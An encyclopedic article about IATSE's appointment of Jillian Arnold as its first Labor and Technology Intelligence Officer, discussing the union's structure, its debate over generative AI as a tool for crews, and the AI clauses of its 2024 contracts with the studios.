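# IATSE's first Labor and Technology Intelligence Officer

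## The appointment and the union that made it

In 2026 the International Alliance of Theatrical Stage Employees (IATSE) appointed the video engineer Jillian Arnold as its first Labor and Technology Intelligence Officer. IATSE is the main union of film, television, theatre, broadcast and live-event crews in the United States and Canada, with more than 170,000 members. Arnold advises the union's president, Matthew D. Loeb, and its other leaders on artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. In announcing the appointment that October, IATSE (2026) said the role would center on how these technologies affect its members' crafts, jobs and working conditions.

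Most of the argument in the industry is about generative AI, software that produces new text, images, sound or video after training on large amounts of existing material. A person types an instruction, or prompt, and the system returns a costume sketch, a voice reading a line or a few seconds of footage. Making any of those used to take equipment and skilled people, many of them IATSE members. Loeb told members in IATSE's *Official Bulletin* for the first quarter of 2026 that AI would "likely be the most profound technological advancement to date".

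Loeb announced the appointment on July 27, 2026, in Toronto, on the first day of a five-day meeting of the union's General Executive Board. Arnold gave the date in the fall 2026 installment of *From The President*, her column in the magazine of IATSE Local 695, the Hollywood branch she led. She wrote that Loeb spoke during the report of the AI Commission, which the union had set up in 2023 to study AI. Representatives of the union's branches sit in on the open sessions of these meetings, so many people inside IATSE probably knew of the appointment long before the press did.

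Arnold was using the title in public by early October. She sat on a panel about AI and entertainment work at the University of California, Irvine, and Matt Coker's October 8 article about it for the UCI School of Social Ecology, *Rewriting Hollywood's digital script*, introduced her as the union's "Labor & Tech Intelligence Officer". Manfredi (2026) reported the appointment on October 23 in *IATSE Names Jillian Arnold Union's First-Ever Labor & Technology Intelligence Officer*, for the entertainment news site TheWrap. The union put out its own release on October 26, thirteen weeks after Toronto, in which Loeb called the new officer a "resource". The Hollywood Reporter then ran an interview under the headline "IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants Crew Members Involved in the Creation of AI Tools"; its opening paragraphs also appear in the Labor Heritage Foundation's *IATSE's First Tech Czar Wants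 Crew Members Involved* (2026).

### Locals, the International and the studios

A film budget traditionally lists the writers, director, producers and lead actors above a line and everyone else below it. Most of IATSE's film and television members work below the line. They include camera operators, sound mixers, editors, lighting technicians, costumers and set painters. The union also represents theatre stagehands and wardrobe staff, broadcast crews and the people who put up trade shows. The union turned 133 in July 2026 and is still taking in newer trades. By January 2026, as IATSE told members in the *Bulletin*, it had a first contract for fifteen visual effects artists at *Saturday Night Live* and was bargaining for eighteen motion capture workers at the game publisher 2K in Petaluma, California.

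A member belongs to a local, which is a branch covering one craft, one area or both. Arnold's local, Local 695, covers production sound, video and projection in Hollywood. Local 480 covers the state of New Mexico, Local 600 represents camera crews across the United States, and Local 891 covers British Columbia and the Yukon. The union's secretary-treasurer, James B. Wood, counted 344 locals in early 2026 and said 163 were at least a hundred years old. The International, as members call the headquarters and its staff, sits above the locals.

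Members deal with the union mostly through their locals, which take calls about unpaid overtime or an unsafe set, keep track of who is working where, and enforce the contract. The International negotiates the large contracts that span many locals, organizes new workplaces, lobbies governments, and helps with costs that a local would struggle to cover alone. Every local pays it a quarterly tax for each member, and some of that money goes back to the locals. Between late July 2025 and late January 2026, the union's Defense Fund paid invoices of about $1.15 million, including roughly $643,000 for bills from locals, $226,000 for education, and $135,000 for lobbying and consultants.

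Delegates from the locals meet in convention every four years and elect the union's general officers. Between conventions, the union is run by the General Executive Board, which consists of the president, the secretary-treasurer and thirteen vice presidents. Several vice presidents also run departments, such as Michael F. Miller Jr., who directs film and television production, and John M. Lewis, who directs Canadian affairs. Arnold has "Officer" in her title, but she was appointed, and neither the union in its release nor Arnold in her column mentioned a seat on the board.

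In film and television, the union usually bargains with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which represents the major studios and streaming services. Although these companies compete for audiences, they negotiate as one party and accept common terms. The Basic Agreement between the AMPTP and the union covers film and television crews in Hollywood, and a companion contract, the Area Standards Agreement, covers crews in much of the rest of the United States. Both run from 2024 to 2027. Canadian crews, theatre stagehands and trade show workers have other contracts. Arnold is supposed to serve all of these workers, but gains negotiated with the AMPTP would not automatically extend to those outside the two agreements.

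An adviser at the International depends on what members report from the workplace. In the same *Bulletin*, the union asked members to tell their local whenever an employer brings AI into their work or uses it to get around a contract, explaining that staff at the International can combine these reports and spot patterns early. Suppose a sound mixer on a Los Angeles series learns that the producer plans to use software to regenerate dialogue that an actor would once have re-recorded with a crew. The mixer calls Local 695. If the local's staff think the plan breaks the contract, they can file a grievance, a formal complaint that may go to arbitration. They can also pass the report to the International. If locals in Georgia and New York have sent in similar reports, someone there has to work out what the software does, which crafts it will reach next and what contract language might deal with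 it.

That last task seems to suit Arnold, but the *Bulletin* article predates her appointment, and the union's October release includes no procedure for locals to send her reports.

### Arnold's career

According to the notes for Audioboom's podcast *Jillian Arnold, IATSE 695* (2025), Arnold started out in aerospace at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, the California center that runs many of the agency's robotic missions to other planets. The Hollywood Reporter listed the Curiosity rover's Mars landing and the Juno mission to Jupiter among her credits, and described her as a former cinematographer as well as a video engineer.

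Her television work was mostly on live shows such as the Oscars, the Emmys and the MTV Video Music Awards. In the biography for a 2024 talk, *AI in Hollywood*, Arnold (2024) called herself a recording and workflow engineer. A recordist on a live show captures the camera feeds and keeps them ready for playback and editing. A workflow engineer designs how those recordings get from camera to storage to editor. The change from tape to digital files has already remade the craft, and Arnold signed off from it in her fall column as "the artist formerly known as the Tape Operator".

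In 2024 she spoke about AI at a workshop for AI researchers and creative professionals at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2025 she gave the keynote at an AI learning day that Local 891 held for its members in British Columbia.

Arnold also has a consulting firm, Mission Critical Media, which sells services similar to those the union now employs her to provide. It offers to help organizations adopt new technology, to plan the retraining of their workers and to advise on contract proposals about AI. In its October release, the union did not mention the firm or say whether the firm would keep taking clients. Arnold has said only that the new job is full-time and that she is giving up live television for it.

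Sources disagree about when Arnold first became president of Local 695. The union's release dated her election to 2020, while the AFL-CIO (2024), the main federation of American unions, dated it to 2021 in a profile for Women's History Month. Her column in the local's magazine, *From the President*, may explain the difference. Shortly before the spring of 2021, she wrote to members as "your next elected President", which would fit a vote late in 2020 and a term that began around the new year. She was the first woman to hold the office in the local's ninety years. According to the union, she was also the first video engineer to hold it, and she won a second term in 2023.

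As president, she ran a local whose members work with electronics all day. The position also led to her most relevant experience for the new post, chairing the union's subcommittee on AI during its 2024 negotiations with the AMPTP. A recruit from a software company or a university would not have bargained over the technology before.

### What the post covers

Arnold wrote that the position "will advise President Loeb and IATSE leadership on technology and innovation" in the service of members. The Hollywood Reporter reported that she would work on contract negotiations, "reskilling and upskilling initiatives", and federal and state policy.

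A technical adviser's value in bargaining is easiest to see when negotiators draft contract language. A clause that restricts "AI" without defining it could cover noise-reduction software that sound crews have used for years, or miss a generative tool sold under another name. Somebody who has built recording systems can tell negotiators what a proposed definition would cover. In the AI principles it published in July 2023, the union committed to sorting the kinds of AI into clear definitions that contracts and laws could use (IATSE, 2023). Arnold told members in the fall that she would spend the rest of 2026 preparing for the talks due in 2027, and asked them to share their experience on set and their ideas for protections.

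Reskilling means training a person for different work, and upskilling means adding to the skills they use in their current job. IATSE already has a Training Trust Fund for this kind of training. Its director, Liz Campos, told the board in January 2026 about new online safety classes and a web guide to free and low-cost courses for each craft. At Irvine, Arnold spoke of giving technical crews "tech literacy training", as the UCI School of Social Ecology paraphrased her. Neither she nor the union has said whether she will design courses, choose them or only tell the fund what members will need.

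Arnold joins public policy work that the union's political department has done for some time under its director, Tyler McIntosh. In 2025, according to IATSE Local 695 (2025), the department rallied the local's members against a provision in Congress that would have stopped states from enforcing AI protections for ten years, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Arnold will do this work as an employee of the International, serving the whole membership instead of one Hollywood local.

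The job covers both Canada and the United States. Lewis, the director of Canadian affairs, explained in the October release that a company with crews in both countries may choose to use an AI system in only one of them. A studio could, for example, try out a shot-planning tool on a series in Vancouver but not on a similar production in Los Angeles, where a different contract applies. The Canadian local would then encounter the tool first, and an officer who hears from both countries could tell the Hollywood locals how it had gone. Lewis expected members in both countries to have "the benefit of an expert voice" when their contracts come up.

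These descriptions combine two jobs. The first is to tell Loeb and his colleagues what a technology can do, and the second is to speak for members in public. Loeb called Arnold "a voice representing members" on both sides of the border, and she has already spoken for crews at Irvine, where she said that below-the-line workers "aren't opposed to new tools" but would refuse to let technology erase their craft. The jobs can conflict, because an adviser is most useful when she reports candidly that a tool works well and will need fewer people, which a public advocate may not want to say during negotiations. It is not yet clear how Arnold will divide her time, and in a year of contract talks advocacy may well crowd out advising.

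### Other union bodies that deal with AI

IATSE had several groups working on AI before it created the post. Arnold has led or served on more than one of them, so her old roles are easy to confuse with the new one.

The oldest is the AI Commission. Loeb announced it on May 11, 2023 (Below the Line, 2023), nine days after Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike with AI among their grievances. He compared AI to the arrival of sound and color in film. The commission was to study how AI might reshape the jobs the union represents, and how contracts, legislation and training could change so that workers share in any productivity gains. IATSE (2023) promised that the commission's members would come from across the union and include specialists from universities and the technology industry. Its first report was due within about eleven weeks, at the board's summer meeting, and it was still reporting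 to the board three years later in Toronto.

Vanessa Holtgrewe chairs the commission. Holtgrewe (2023) wrote in *AI Insight Forum*, a statement to a United States Senate forum, that she had been an assistant director of the union's film and television department since 2014, and by January 2026 she was also a union vice president. A commission whose chair and members have other jobs can produce a study and recommendations, but it is less well placed to answer a negotiator's question at short notice or to follow a class of software from one release to the next. Arnold can do that work full-time. The union has not said whether she now sits on the commission, supplies it with research or works separately from it.

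The AI subcommittee that Arnold chaired in 2024 dealt with a single set of negotiations with one group of employers, while the new post also covers Canada, theatre, broadcasting and trade shows. Mission Critical Media's website ties her role as chair to "the 2024 IATSE-AMPTP negotiations", and the union's release used similar terms. Her biography for the NeurIPS talk that December and the podcast notes of March 2025 still present her as the chair, months after the new contracts had taken effect. The group may have gone on meeting, or the title may just have stayed in her biography.

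Some locals have their own technology committees. At the start of 2025, Arnold told members of Local 695 in *From the President* that she was asking a newly formed Technical Trends Task Force to work out what they needed from emerging technology. Its meetings were open to anyone interested and were due to start after the general membership meeting on February 8. Such a committee knows its own craft well, and its members can test a new recording system on an actual job, but they cannot easily see whether editors, costume designers or stagehands are dealing with the same supplier. Comparing experiences across 344 locals is work for the International, and probably the strongest practical case for having a full-time person there.

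On December 4, 2026, the union added to these arrangements by announcing a partnership with the Mozilla Foundation to study and address the effects of AI on entertainment workers (IATSE, 2026).

### What the union has not spelled out

IATSE's October release did not state the post's budget, staffing or length of term, and neither did Arnold's column. The union does publish figures of this kind, and accounts for the Defense Fund to the cent. An officer working alone for camera crews, stagehands, editors and makeup artists in two countries would have to choose a few technologies to follow closely and rely on the locals for the rest, while one with a handful of engineers and a research budget could also test products and check suppliers' claims about them.

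Her position within the union has changed too. The members of Local 695 elected her as their president and could have voted her out. In her new post, she advises Loeb, the union president who chose her. Members who think the union is too soft or too hard on AI have no vote on her position and would have to take the matter up with the elected officers.

The union has not said that Arnold will have any right to inspect the systems employers use. She may need one, because much AI use happens where crews cannot see it, inside a studio's planning department or at an outside supplier. IATSE's recent experience with subcontracting suggests that such information is hard to get even when a contract requires it. In the 2024 negotiations, the union won a rule that producers must notify it when they intend to subcontract its members' work. By early 2026, IATSE was telling members that the rule had proved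 difficult to administer. The studios' labor relations staff struggled to get their own productions to report, and some employers seemed reluctant to investigate for fear of what they would find. The union was turning to formal information requests and grievances, and it asked members to report every subcontract they came across. Arnold will also depend heavily on what crews happen to notice.

No one at the union has claimed that Arnold can approve or block an AI tool. Appointing her could not give her that power over a studio, because a union's internal appointment places no duty on an employer. The power would have to come from a law or from a contract the studio had signed. Loeb could, without any employer's consent, ask locals to consult Arnold before they accept terms on AI, or have her review every such clause before a vote. He announced nothing like this in the October release, so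 for now a local that negotiates its own contract appears free to ignore her advice.

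## The argument that AI is a tool for crews

IATSE's leaders have mostly dealt with AI by accepting it and bargaining over its use. Their reasons are spread over three years of statements, but they amount to an argument:

1. Generative AI is a tool, as sound recording, color film and computer graphics were.
2. Tools need skilled people to operate them.
3. IATSE members, once trained, will be those people.
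4. The union should therefore accept AI, train its members and bargain over the terms.

Most of this argument goes back to IATSE's *Core Principles for Applications of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Technology*, eight commitments that the union released on July 5, 2023. The union promised a comprehensive response, research, collaboration with allied groups, education, organizing in new kinds of job, defense of members' job security and jurisdiction (the work that union contracts reserve for members), lobbying, and collective bargaining. Under education, it pointed out that its members had adapted to new technology for 130 years and had developed many of the industry's tools. It also said they had a right to "adequate training and upskilling opportunities".

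On job security, the union wrote that AI "should not lead to job losses but rather should serve as a tool". This is a demand on employers rather than a prediction. Members who hear that AI is a tool may conclude that productions will always need crews, while hearing that it should be one may lead them to conclude that somebody has to make employers use it that way. IATSE has used both versions. Holtgrewe, the AI Commission's chair, sat on a 2025 panel whose speakers, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Entertainment Labor Leaders Discuss AI’s Impact*, wanted AI regarded as a tool rather than a replacement for "human-made work".

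### Arnold's statements since 2024

Arnold's view was at first closer to the prediction. In *Let's chat about GPT*, a spring 2024 column for IATSE Local 695, she called AI "inevitable at this point" and told members they could greet it with terror or curiosity. She recalled being frightened while filming a parachute test for NASA in a wind tunnel, harnessed sixty feet up, and argued that problem-solving starts with fear. At the time, she described the members' task as getting past the fear and being creative with what was coming.

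She was more suspicious by the summer, at least of the people selling the technology. In *Let's Meet the Press…*, also for IATSE Local 695, she noted that *Air Head*, a short film made to show off OpenAI's video generator Sora, had needed traditional effects work to finish. She also criticized the producer Tyler Perry, who had called for limits on AI while using it to save himself hours in the makeup chair. She asked how he could call for worker protections "while simultaneously displacing workers."

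From 2025, Arnold wrote more about who designs the technology. In *Let's talk about Tomorrowland*, written for IATSE Local 695, she urged members to help "co-create" the technology's future. Her winter 2026 piece for the local, *Let's talk about … AI and Washington, D.C*, called for workers to have "a real voice in how AI is built and deployed". That fall, in the local's *Let's talk… Part 1*, she cited Pope Leo XIV's letter on AI in support of a "people-first vision" and wrote that work in the industry was contracting. When IATSE announced its partnership with the Mozilla Foundation in December, she said the two organizations could "create worker-centric technologies, and hold technology companies accountable".

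She still expects the industry to adopt AI. In 2024 she asked members to adapt to it, but by late 2026 she was also asking technology companies to take responsibility for their products.

### What happened with earlier tools

Like Loeb, the producer Cary Woods compares AI with the arrival of sound, and also with digital cameras and computer graphics. Woods (2026) writes in *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter* that none of them "eliminated the need for creative vision". Even if that is true, a set painter can still lose work. Sound created the crafts that Local 695 represents, but it also put thousands of musicians who accompanied silent films in theaters out of work.

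Computer graphics are a more uncomfortable precedent. They created a large new workforce of visual effects artists, but outside the union, and IATSE has only recently begun to organize them. In *These IATSE Artists Are Voting ‘No’ on Their Next Contract*, a July 2024 article in TheWrap, people inside the union cited this history as a reason to get into AI early. It is a good reason, but the history also shows that a new tool can create a lot of skilled work without any of it going to existing members.

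Some artists doubt that generative AI belongs in this series. Phil Saunders, a concept designer who worked on Iron Man's suits, told TheWrap that it is "nothing like CGI". Each earlier technology was a complex system he had to learn, and learning it made him more skilled. With AI, he said, his eleven-year-old could type a prompt as well as he could after thirty years in the business.

Saunders probably overstates this. A child can generate a good picture of a spaceship, but a professional knows whether anyone can build it, light it and fit an actor inside. MovieLabs, a research venture of the major studios, has published a vocabulary for using film terms such as "tracking shot" and "J-cut" (a cut in which the next shot's sound starts before its picture) in generative systems. It believes the language of the craft is still the best way to describe what one wants. Still, learning when to use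 a J-cut takes years, and a producer in a hurry may settle for learning what it is, which takes an afternoon.

### How many operators a tool needs

When productions moved from tape to digital recorders, each set still needed a sound mixer to place the microphones, balance the voices and notice a refrigerator humming behind the dialogue. An image model is different because it produces the images an illustrator is hired to make.

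Saunders told TheWrap that a job that might once have taken ten illustrators three months could be finished by two, using AI, in three weeks. Paid work would fall from about 130 weeks to six, or roughly 95 percent. The numbers are hypothetical, but the example shows a gap in the argument. The tool still needs skilled people to operate it, but it needs only two of them, and the other eight illustrators have no job.

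The union's conclusion would hold only if the number of productions grew about as fast as the labor in each one shrank. Woods expects AI to bring stories to the screen that would otherwise never get there, which would create some new work. The software company Adobe makes a similar case in *Sundance Dispatch* (2026), an account of two short films made with its products. But Adobe promotes how much "a small, independent team can create", and a small team employs few people.

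Arnold's point about *Air Head* is some evidence on the other side, since Sora needed more traditional labor than its publicity suggested. But that was an early version of Sora. Video generators have improved a great deal since spring 2024, and work that exists only to repair a model's mistakes will likely shrink as the models improve.

### When an agent does the whole job

So far the operator has been a person who types an instruction and looks at the result. An AI agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps and carries them out using other programs. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, is a current example. The user describes a task in ordinary language, and the software reads files, writes and runs commands, and corrects errors as it goes, stopping when it needs permission.

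Anthropic built Claude Code for programmers, but much of the work between the set and the editing room also consists of moving and converting files. Suppose a production gives an agent access to the day's recordings, and a technician writes it one instruction at eight in the evening. By morning, the agent has copied the files, checked the copies, matched sound to picture, made smaller versions for the editors and named everything by scene and take.

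Whether she operated anything depends on what "operate" means. She chose the goal, decided what the agent could access, and will take the blame if take four is missing, but she did not work the machine step by step, as a tape operator did. That makes her a supervisor, and a good supervisor needs to know the craft to notice that the sound has slipped two frames out of sync. But she could start the same job for five shows, and so could a coordinator in the producer's office who has never been on a set. The union's negotiators seem to have anticipated some of this. The 2024 contracts, as TheWrap quoted them, cover employees who enter prompts and those "otherwise overseeing the use of the AI System".

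AI tools can also blur the line between crafts. The union's Local 700, the Editors Guild, asks members to report every AI tool they use on a form in its *Emerging Technologies*. The form's examples include generated dialogue that stands in for recorded lines and generated video used for placeholder shots. The form also covers "scope creep", when an employer uses new software to give someone another department's work. An editor who generates a missing shot, for example, may be doing a visual effects artist's job. If both belong to IATSE, a trained member would indeed be operating the tool, but another member would have lost the work.

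### Who gets trained

The claim that IATSE members will operate the AI also assumes that employers will pick them. Union insiders told TheWrap that, under the 2024 contracts, only a member of the local that covers a job may use AI to do it. Saunders thought a producer could get around this by designing most of a film with AI before hiring an art department.

In June 2026 the director Martin Scorsese appeared in a promotional video for FLUX, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, after using generative AI to prepare storyboards. The Art Directors Guild, IATSE's Local 800, responded that this work fell within its members' jurisdiction, in a statement reproduced in The Playlist's *Art Directors Guild Blasts Martin Scorsese For Embracing Job-Killing Generative AI*. A course for illustrators would not have helped them much, because Scorsese was making the pictures himself.

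People outside the union can also learn to use AI tools. *The Company Behind AI Film 'Hell Grind' Wants to Teach You How* (Patton, 2026) reports that the AI video company Higgsfield offers a free academy with the prompts behind feature-length AI films such as *Hell Grind*. If the skill is easy to learn, a union course doesn't give members much advantage over outsiders. The advantage would have to come from what members already know about film, or from their union contract.

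Delhauer wrote in *Building Solidarity* that by the fall of 2023, IATSE's education department had assembled a playlist of AI video courses on LinkedIn Learning, and the IATSE Training Trust Fund was giving every member a free account. Local 891 held an AI learning day in 2025. That year, Local 695 asked its members which skills they wanted to learn and what education the local could provide, Arnold wrote in IATSE Local 695's *Let’s talk about what’s trending…*. She added that talks with the studios about the retraining program in the 2024 contracts had begun in November 2024.

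Neither Delhauer nor Arnold reported how many people had taken a course, finished one or found work through it, and nothing in their accounts shows that training preserves jobs. A convincing test would compare the hours worked over the next year or two by members who took the courses and similar members who did not. The union would also need to know the total hours in each craft, because trained members could find work even as their craft shrinks. If only two of ten illustrator jobs remain, trained applicants may well get them, and the course will look like a success even though the craft has lost eight jobs.

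Some potential students may not want the lessons. After speaking to college teachers in the fall of 2025, Arnold wrote that she was surprised by how reluctant young artists were to use AI in their work.

### "Made for humans, by humans"

When IATSE (2026) announced Arnold's appointment, it said she would help ensure that productions "remain authentically made for humans, by humans". She seems to have brought the phrase with her, since her biography on the website of her firm, Mission Critical Media, contained almost the same words at the time of the 2024 talks.

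The union might mean that people make the creative decisions, or that people do most of the work. These usually go together on a film set, but AI can separate them. The union cannot mean that no generated image may appear on screen, because its contracts let employers assign members to use AI.

In a scene where two actors argue on the deck of a ferry, the crew might build a few yards of railing on a stage and use a generative model to create the harbor behind them. People still act, light, shoot, dress and record the scene. If the production designer chooses the harbor's period and weather and corrects it through twenty versions, people also make the decisions about the background, although the scenic painters who might have produced it get no work from it. If the producer types "busy harbor at dusk" and takes the first result, the model determines most of the harbor's appearance. An audience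 would probably call the scene human-made in either case.

Without a stage, someone in the producer's office could generate sixty clips of the same argument, with no actors or camera. An editor would then choose nine, decide whose face to show during the cruelest line, and add sound. These creative decisions could make or ruin the scene. But nobody would have given the performances, so "by humans" would describe little beyond the editing, and one editor would have worked where the ferry set employed dozens of people.

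The union's other slogans do not settle the case. *Creative Labor Issues for Arts Graduates* (2026), from the arts education network a2ru, lists among IATSE's convictions that AI cannot "serve as a co-creator". Yet an unsigned passage on Mission Critical Media's website describes AI output as "authored by the machine", not by the person who prompted it. If that is right, the machine authored the sixty clips. IATSE may mean only that nobody should credit or pay software as a colleague, which leaves open how much of a film software can make.

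### Kathleen Kennedy's framework

A group convened by Kathleen Kennedy, the producer and former president of Lucasfilm, has proposed more exact terms than "AI". She and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, began holding private meetings between filmmakers, studio executives and technologists in November 2023. *First Look* (Rushfield, 2026), published in the entertainment newsletter The Ankler on August 20, 2026, contained the group's first public statement, which followed a weekend event with 120 participants. The group complained that "AI" had come to cover everything from a familiar editing feature to a synthetic performance.

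A summary on the website magpie.ae lists the three categories. The first is utility AI, which handles technical tasks such as removing noise or enlarging an image. The second is "human generative workflows", in which artists direct generative models inside professional software, sometimes train them on their own art, and revise the results in detail. The group's example is Connie He's animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, made with a Google model. The third is machine-generative material, which is made from prompts alone and substitutes for human work.

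By these definitions, the designer's harbor is a human generative workflow and the producer's is machine-generative, even though a full crew is on the stage in front of it. The sixty clips are also machine-generative, although a person edited them. But if an artist working alone trained a model on her own drawings and reworked the argument scene frame by frame, her scene would move into the approved category.

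Kennedy's group sorts AI by creative control, while IATSE's principle on job security is about whether people lose work. Both oppose using material generated from prompts alone to replace artists, and Kennedy's categories could help the union's negotiators, who want clear definitions of AI for their contracts. They differ on rotoscoping, the tracing of a moving figure frame by frame so the background can be replaced. The group counts it as a utility, but visual effects artists, whom IATSE is trying to organize, earn wages for it.

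Studio executives can easily accept the language of human control. Albert Cheng, who runs the AI studio at Amazon MGM Studios, favors a "creator in the loop", with people still making the decisions, according to Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026). A production could meet that standard with a director, an editor and a much smaller crew.

### Members who want to refuse AI

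In July 2024, while IATSE members voted on the contracts now in force, some members of the Art Directors Guild campaigned against them. They wanted a rule like the one won by the screenwriters' union, the Writers Guild of America, which bars studios from forcing writers to use AI. Zach Berger, a creature designer who had served on the Art Directors Guild's AI task force, said he found no trace of its proposals in the deal. Three people who knew about the preparations told TheWrap that IATSE's local task forces had submitted ideas like the writers' rule, but none could say at what stage those ideas were dropped. Chris Brandt, a storyboard artist, expected the contract to pass and said, "I don't see a future for me in this industry if it passes."

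The union declined to comment, but the insiders again said that getting into AI early keeps the work from going non-union. Outside the union, entertainment labor lawyer Ivy Kagan Bierman praised IATSE's AI terms in Loeb & Loeb's *How IATSE’s AI Protections Are More Evolved Than the Other Guilds* (2024) because they cover cases where one employee's use of AI displaces another.

A further defense is that the union represents at least 80 crafts, by Holtgrewe's count, and a right to refuse "AI" would mean different things to a storyboard artist and a sound editor. A single rule for everyone would therefore be hard to write, but that does not explain why illustrators could not have had their own. The Hollywood locals hold separate talks with the studios on craft-specific issues, and they had finished those talks that spring.

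A right to refuse would protect an illustrator from having to use the software, but a producer who wants AI images could still hire someone willing to use it. Saunders noted that the guild has no minimum staffing rule, so a studio can hire fewer illustrators from the start.

In its statement about Scorsese, the Art Directors Guild said such models were probably built on artists' work taken without consent or pay. Training crew members to use the models does not resolve that objection. IATSE addressed it in the Core Principles by promising to seek fair compensation for workers whose material AI companies use.

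The harshest critics think union leaders have given in. Marc Wells wrote in the World Socialist Web Site's *Why the Hollywood unions actually “didn’t put up a fight” this year* (2026) that Hollywood's unions "act as extensions of management". He was attacking the 2026 contracts of the writers, actors and directors, so the article is poor evidence about IATSE, which was not renegotiating its main studio contracts that year. But the suspicion is common elsewhere in the labor movement. Arria reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* (2026) that members of several unions were pushing back against leaders who had embraced AI.

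IATSE answers the charge by arguing that bargaining protects people sooner than waiting for a law that, as it wrote in 2023, "may never come at all". A union that accepts a tool also does not have to accept any particular terms for it. But the writers won their right to refuse AI after striking for nearly five months, while IATSE settled in 2024 without a strike and did not win that right.

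## What the 2024 contracts say about AI

Three of IATSE's contracts with the AMPTP have almost the same rules on AI. The fullest version is in IATSE's *Basic Agreement* (2024), in Article L and a sideletter, a signed letter that adds to the contract. IATSE's Area Standards memorandum (2024) contains a nearly identical article. The third contract, the Videotape Agreement, covers talk shows, game shows, award shows and other programs of the kind Arnold used to work on. IATSE's Videotape memorandum (2024) incorporates Article L by reference. When members ratified the first two contracts, IATSE counted roughly 45,000 workers under the Basic Agreement and 25,000 under the Area Standards Agreement.

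Article L took effect on August 4, 2024, although Loeb did not sign the finished Basic Agreement until November 3, 2025. Before the vote, members received IATSE's summary (2024), which carried a warning on every page that it was not contract language. In places, the summary describes the AI terms as more generous than they are.

### Which software the rules cover

Article L(a) defines AI as a machine's ability to solve problems or perform tasks through analysis and logic, and to improve as it takes in more data. An "AI System" is any system with AI as a core function. Machine learning, deep learning and generative AI are defined separately. A studio cannot avoid the rules by giving a product another name.

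The contracts define generative AI but barely use the term. Their rules on assignments, prompts, consultation and legal claims all refer to AI Systems in general, so they cover software that learns to schedule a shoot or sort footage as well as image generators. This breadth helps crews because software that doesn't generate images can also take over their work.

Some products will still be hard to classify. An editing program with one generative feature contains AI, but a studio could argue that AI is not its core function. Article L(b) also lets producers keep using "traditional AI" and other digital tools as they have in the past, and its examples include visual effects and sound effects. It does not settle whether this covers a familiar tool that gains a generative feature in an update, so the union could argue that the updated tool is a new system even if the studio considers it past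 practice.

As a rule of thumb, the Editors Guild tells its members that anything that runs in the cloud or charges by the credit is probably generative AI. The rule helps members fill in the guild's reporting form, but the studios never agreed to it, and some generative models run on an ordinary workstation.

### What an employer may assign

Article L(c)(2)(i) allows a producer to use new technology for any part of a production, including the creative parts, and to require employees to work with any AI System or its output. Employees assigned to prompt or oversee a system stay under the union contract during that work. The producer must pay them union wages and benefits from the first hour, and the union can claim any unpaid amount.

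This clause protects an employee to whom the producer has given an AI task, but it does not require the producer to give the task to a covered employee. The union insiders who said that only a member of the relevant local may use AI for that local's work were therefore claiming more than the clause provides. To reserve the work for its members, the union has to rely on the jurisdiction clauses in its locals' own agreements, which Article L(g) leaves unchanged. If a local's agreement reserves illustration for its members, that probably includes illustrating with AI. But if a producer's assistant generates some pictures for a meeting, the union would first have to show that this was illustration under that agreement.

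In its guidance, the Editors Guild tells members that the employer has the right to use new technologies and that they may consult with the employer if time allows. It adds that the producer alone decides whether to use or reject an AI system, though it does not explicitly say that members cannot refuse to use AI. Members who suspect that an assignment breaks a contract can raise it with the employer or call the guild. Refusing on the spot is risky, because labor arbitrators generally expect employees to do disputed work first and file a grievance afterwards, unless the work is dangerous or illegal.

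Article L(c)(2)(iii) provides the right to consult. The employee has to ask for the meeting, and the producer has to hold it only if the production schedule leaves time. The clause sets no minimum notice and does not entitle the union to attend, nor does it require the producer to explain how the system works or delay the assignment until they have met. If a producer tells a costume designer on Monday afternoon to generate forty sketches by Tuesday morning, she can ask for a consultation, but the producer can answer, perhaps truthfully, that there is no time.

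If there was plenty of time and the producer ignored her, the union could take the case to arbitration, where it would have to put a value on a conversation that never took place. A producer can satisfy the clause by listening, without changing anything.

### The prompt clause

Article L(c)(2)(ii) is the closest the contracts come to banning the replacement of crew members with AI. A producer may not require an employee to "provide prompts furnished by the employee" during covered work if the result is "the displacement of any covered employee". This rule applies from the moment the producer gives the order.

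To win a case, the union would need to show that the producer required the prompts, that the employee supplied them while doing covered work, and that a covered employee lost work as a result. Article L defines neither "prompt" nor "displacement". The Editors Guild's own definition of a prompt covers almost anything a user gives a system to direct it, including images, audio and annotations. An arbitrator might find this definition persuasive but would not have to follow it.

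The odd phrase "provide prompts furnished by the employee" can also be read in two ways. It could mean that a producer may not make employees hand over prompts they have written so that lower-paid workers can reuse them. Or it could mean that a producer may not require employees to write prompts at all when doing so would put someone out of work. IATSE gave members the broader version, leaving out the words "furnished by the employee". The broader reading fits the clause's purpose better, since most displacement would come from using prompts rather than from handing them over. The studios could reply that this reading gives the omitted words no effect, and that arbitrators prefer readings that give every word an effect.

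Even under the broad reading, the prompt clause leaves large gaps. It does not cover an editor who generates a shot without being ordered to, or a director who writes the prompts himself, since he is not a covered employee. And because producers may require employees to work with AI output, a studio can have its own executives generate images and then assign a set designer to work from them. At ratification, IATSE quoted Loeb as citing "critical protections preventing misuse of artificial intelligence from displacing IATSE members", but the prompt clause prevents only one kind of misuse.

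### Notice, retraining and displacement pay

Workers who have already lost a job to AI may get more from the sideletter to the Basic Agreement than from Article L. In the sideletter, the AMPTP accepts that a producer must negotiate over AI's impact on employees if the union asks, to the extent the law requires. If a producer refused, the union could file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that enforces the duty to bargain.

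The sideletter also incorporates the "Technological Change" clauses that many of the Hollywood locals already had in their contracts. Locals without such a clause get the benefit of the others'. The Videotape Agreement also has one, Article 43 in the text published by the AMPTP. That article refers to identical clauses in other unions' contracts, so the locals' versions are probably similar.

Article 43 gives the producer an unrestricted right to make technological changes, which no arbitrator can review. To count under the article, a change must directly alter the number of employees, materially change a job description or demand substantially different skills. The producer must give the union at least thirty days' written notice. If the change permanently displaces someone who is qualified for another available job, the producer must try to retrain that person at its own expense. Otherwise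 the person can apply within thirty days for displacement pay, which depends on their "qualified years" with that producer. One or two qualified years bring one week's pay, five to nine bring three weeks' pay, and twenty or more bring ten weeks' pay. If the job has changed enough, either side can ask to negotiate a new rate.

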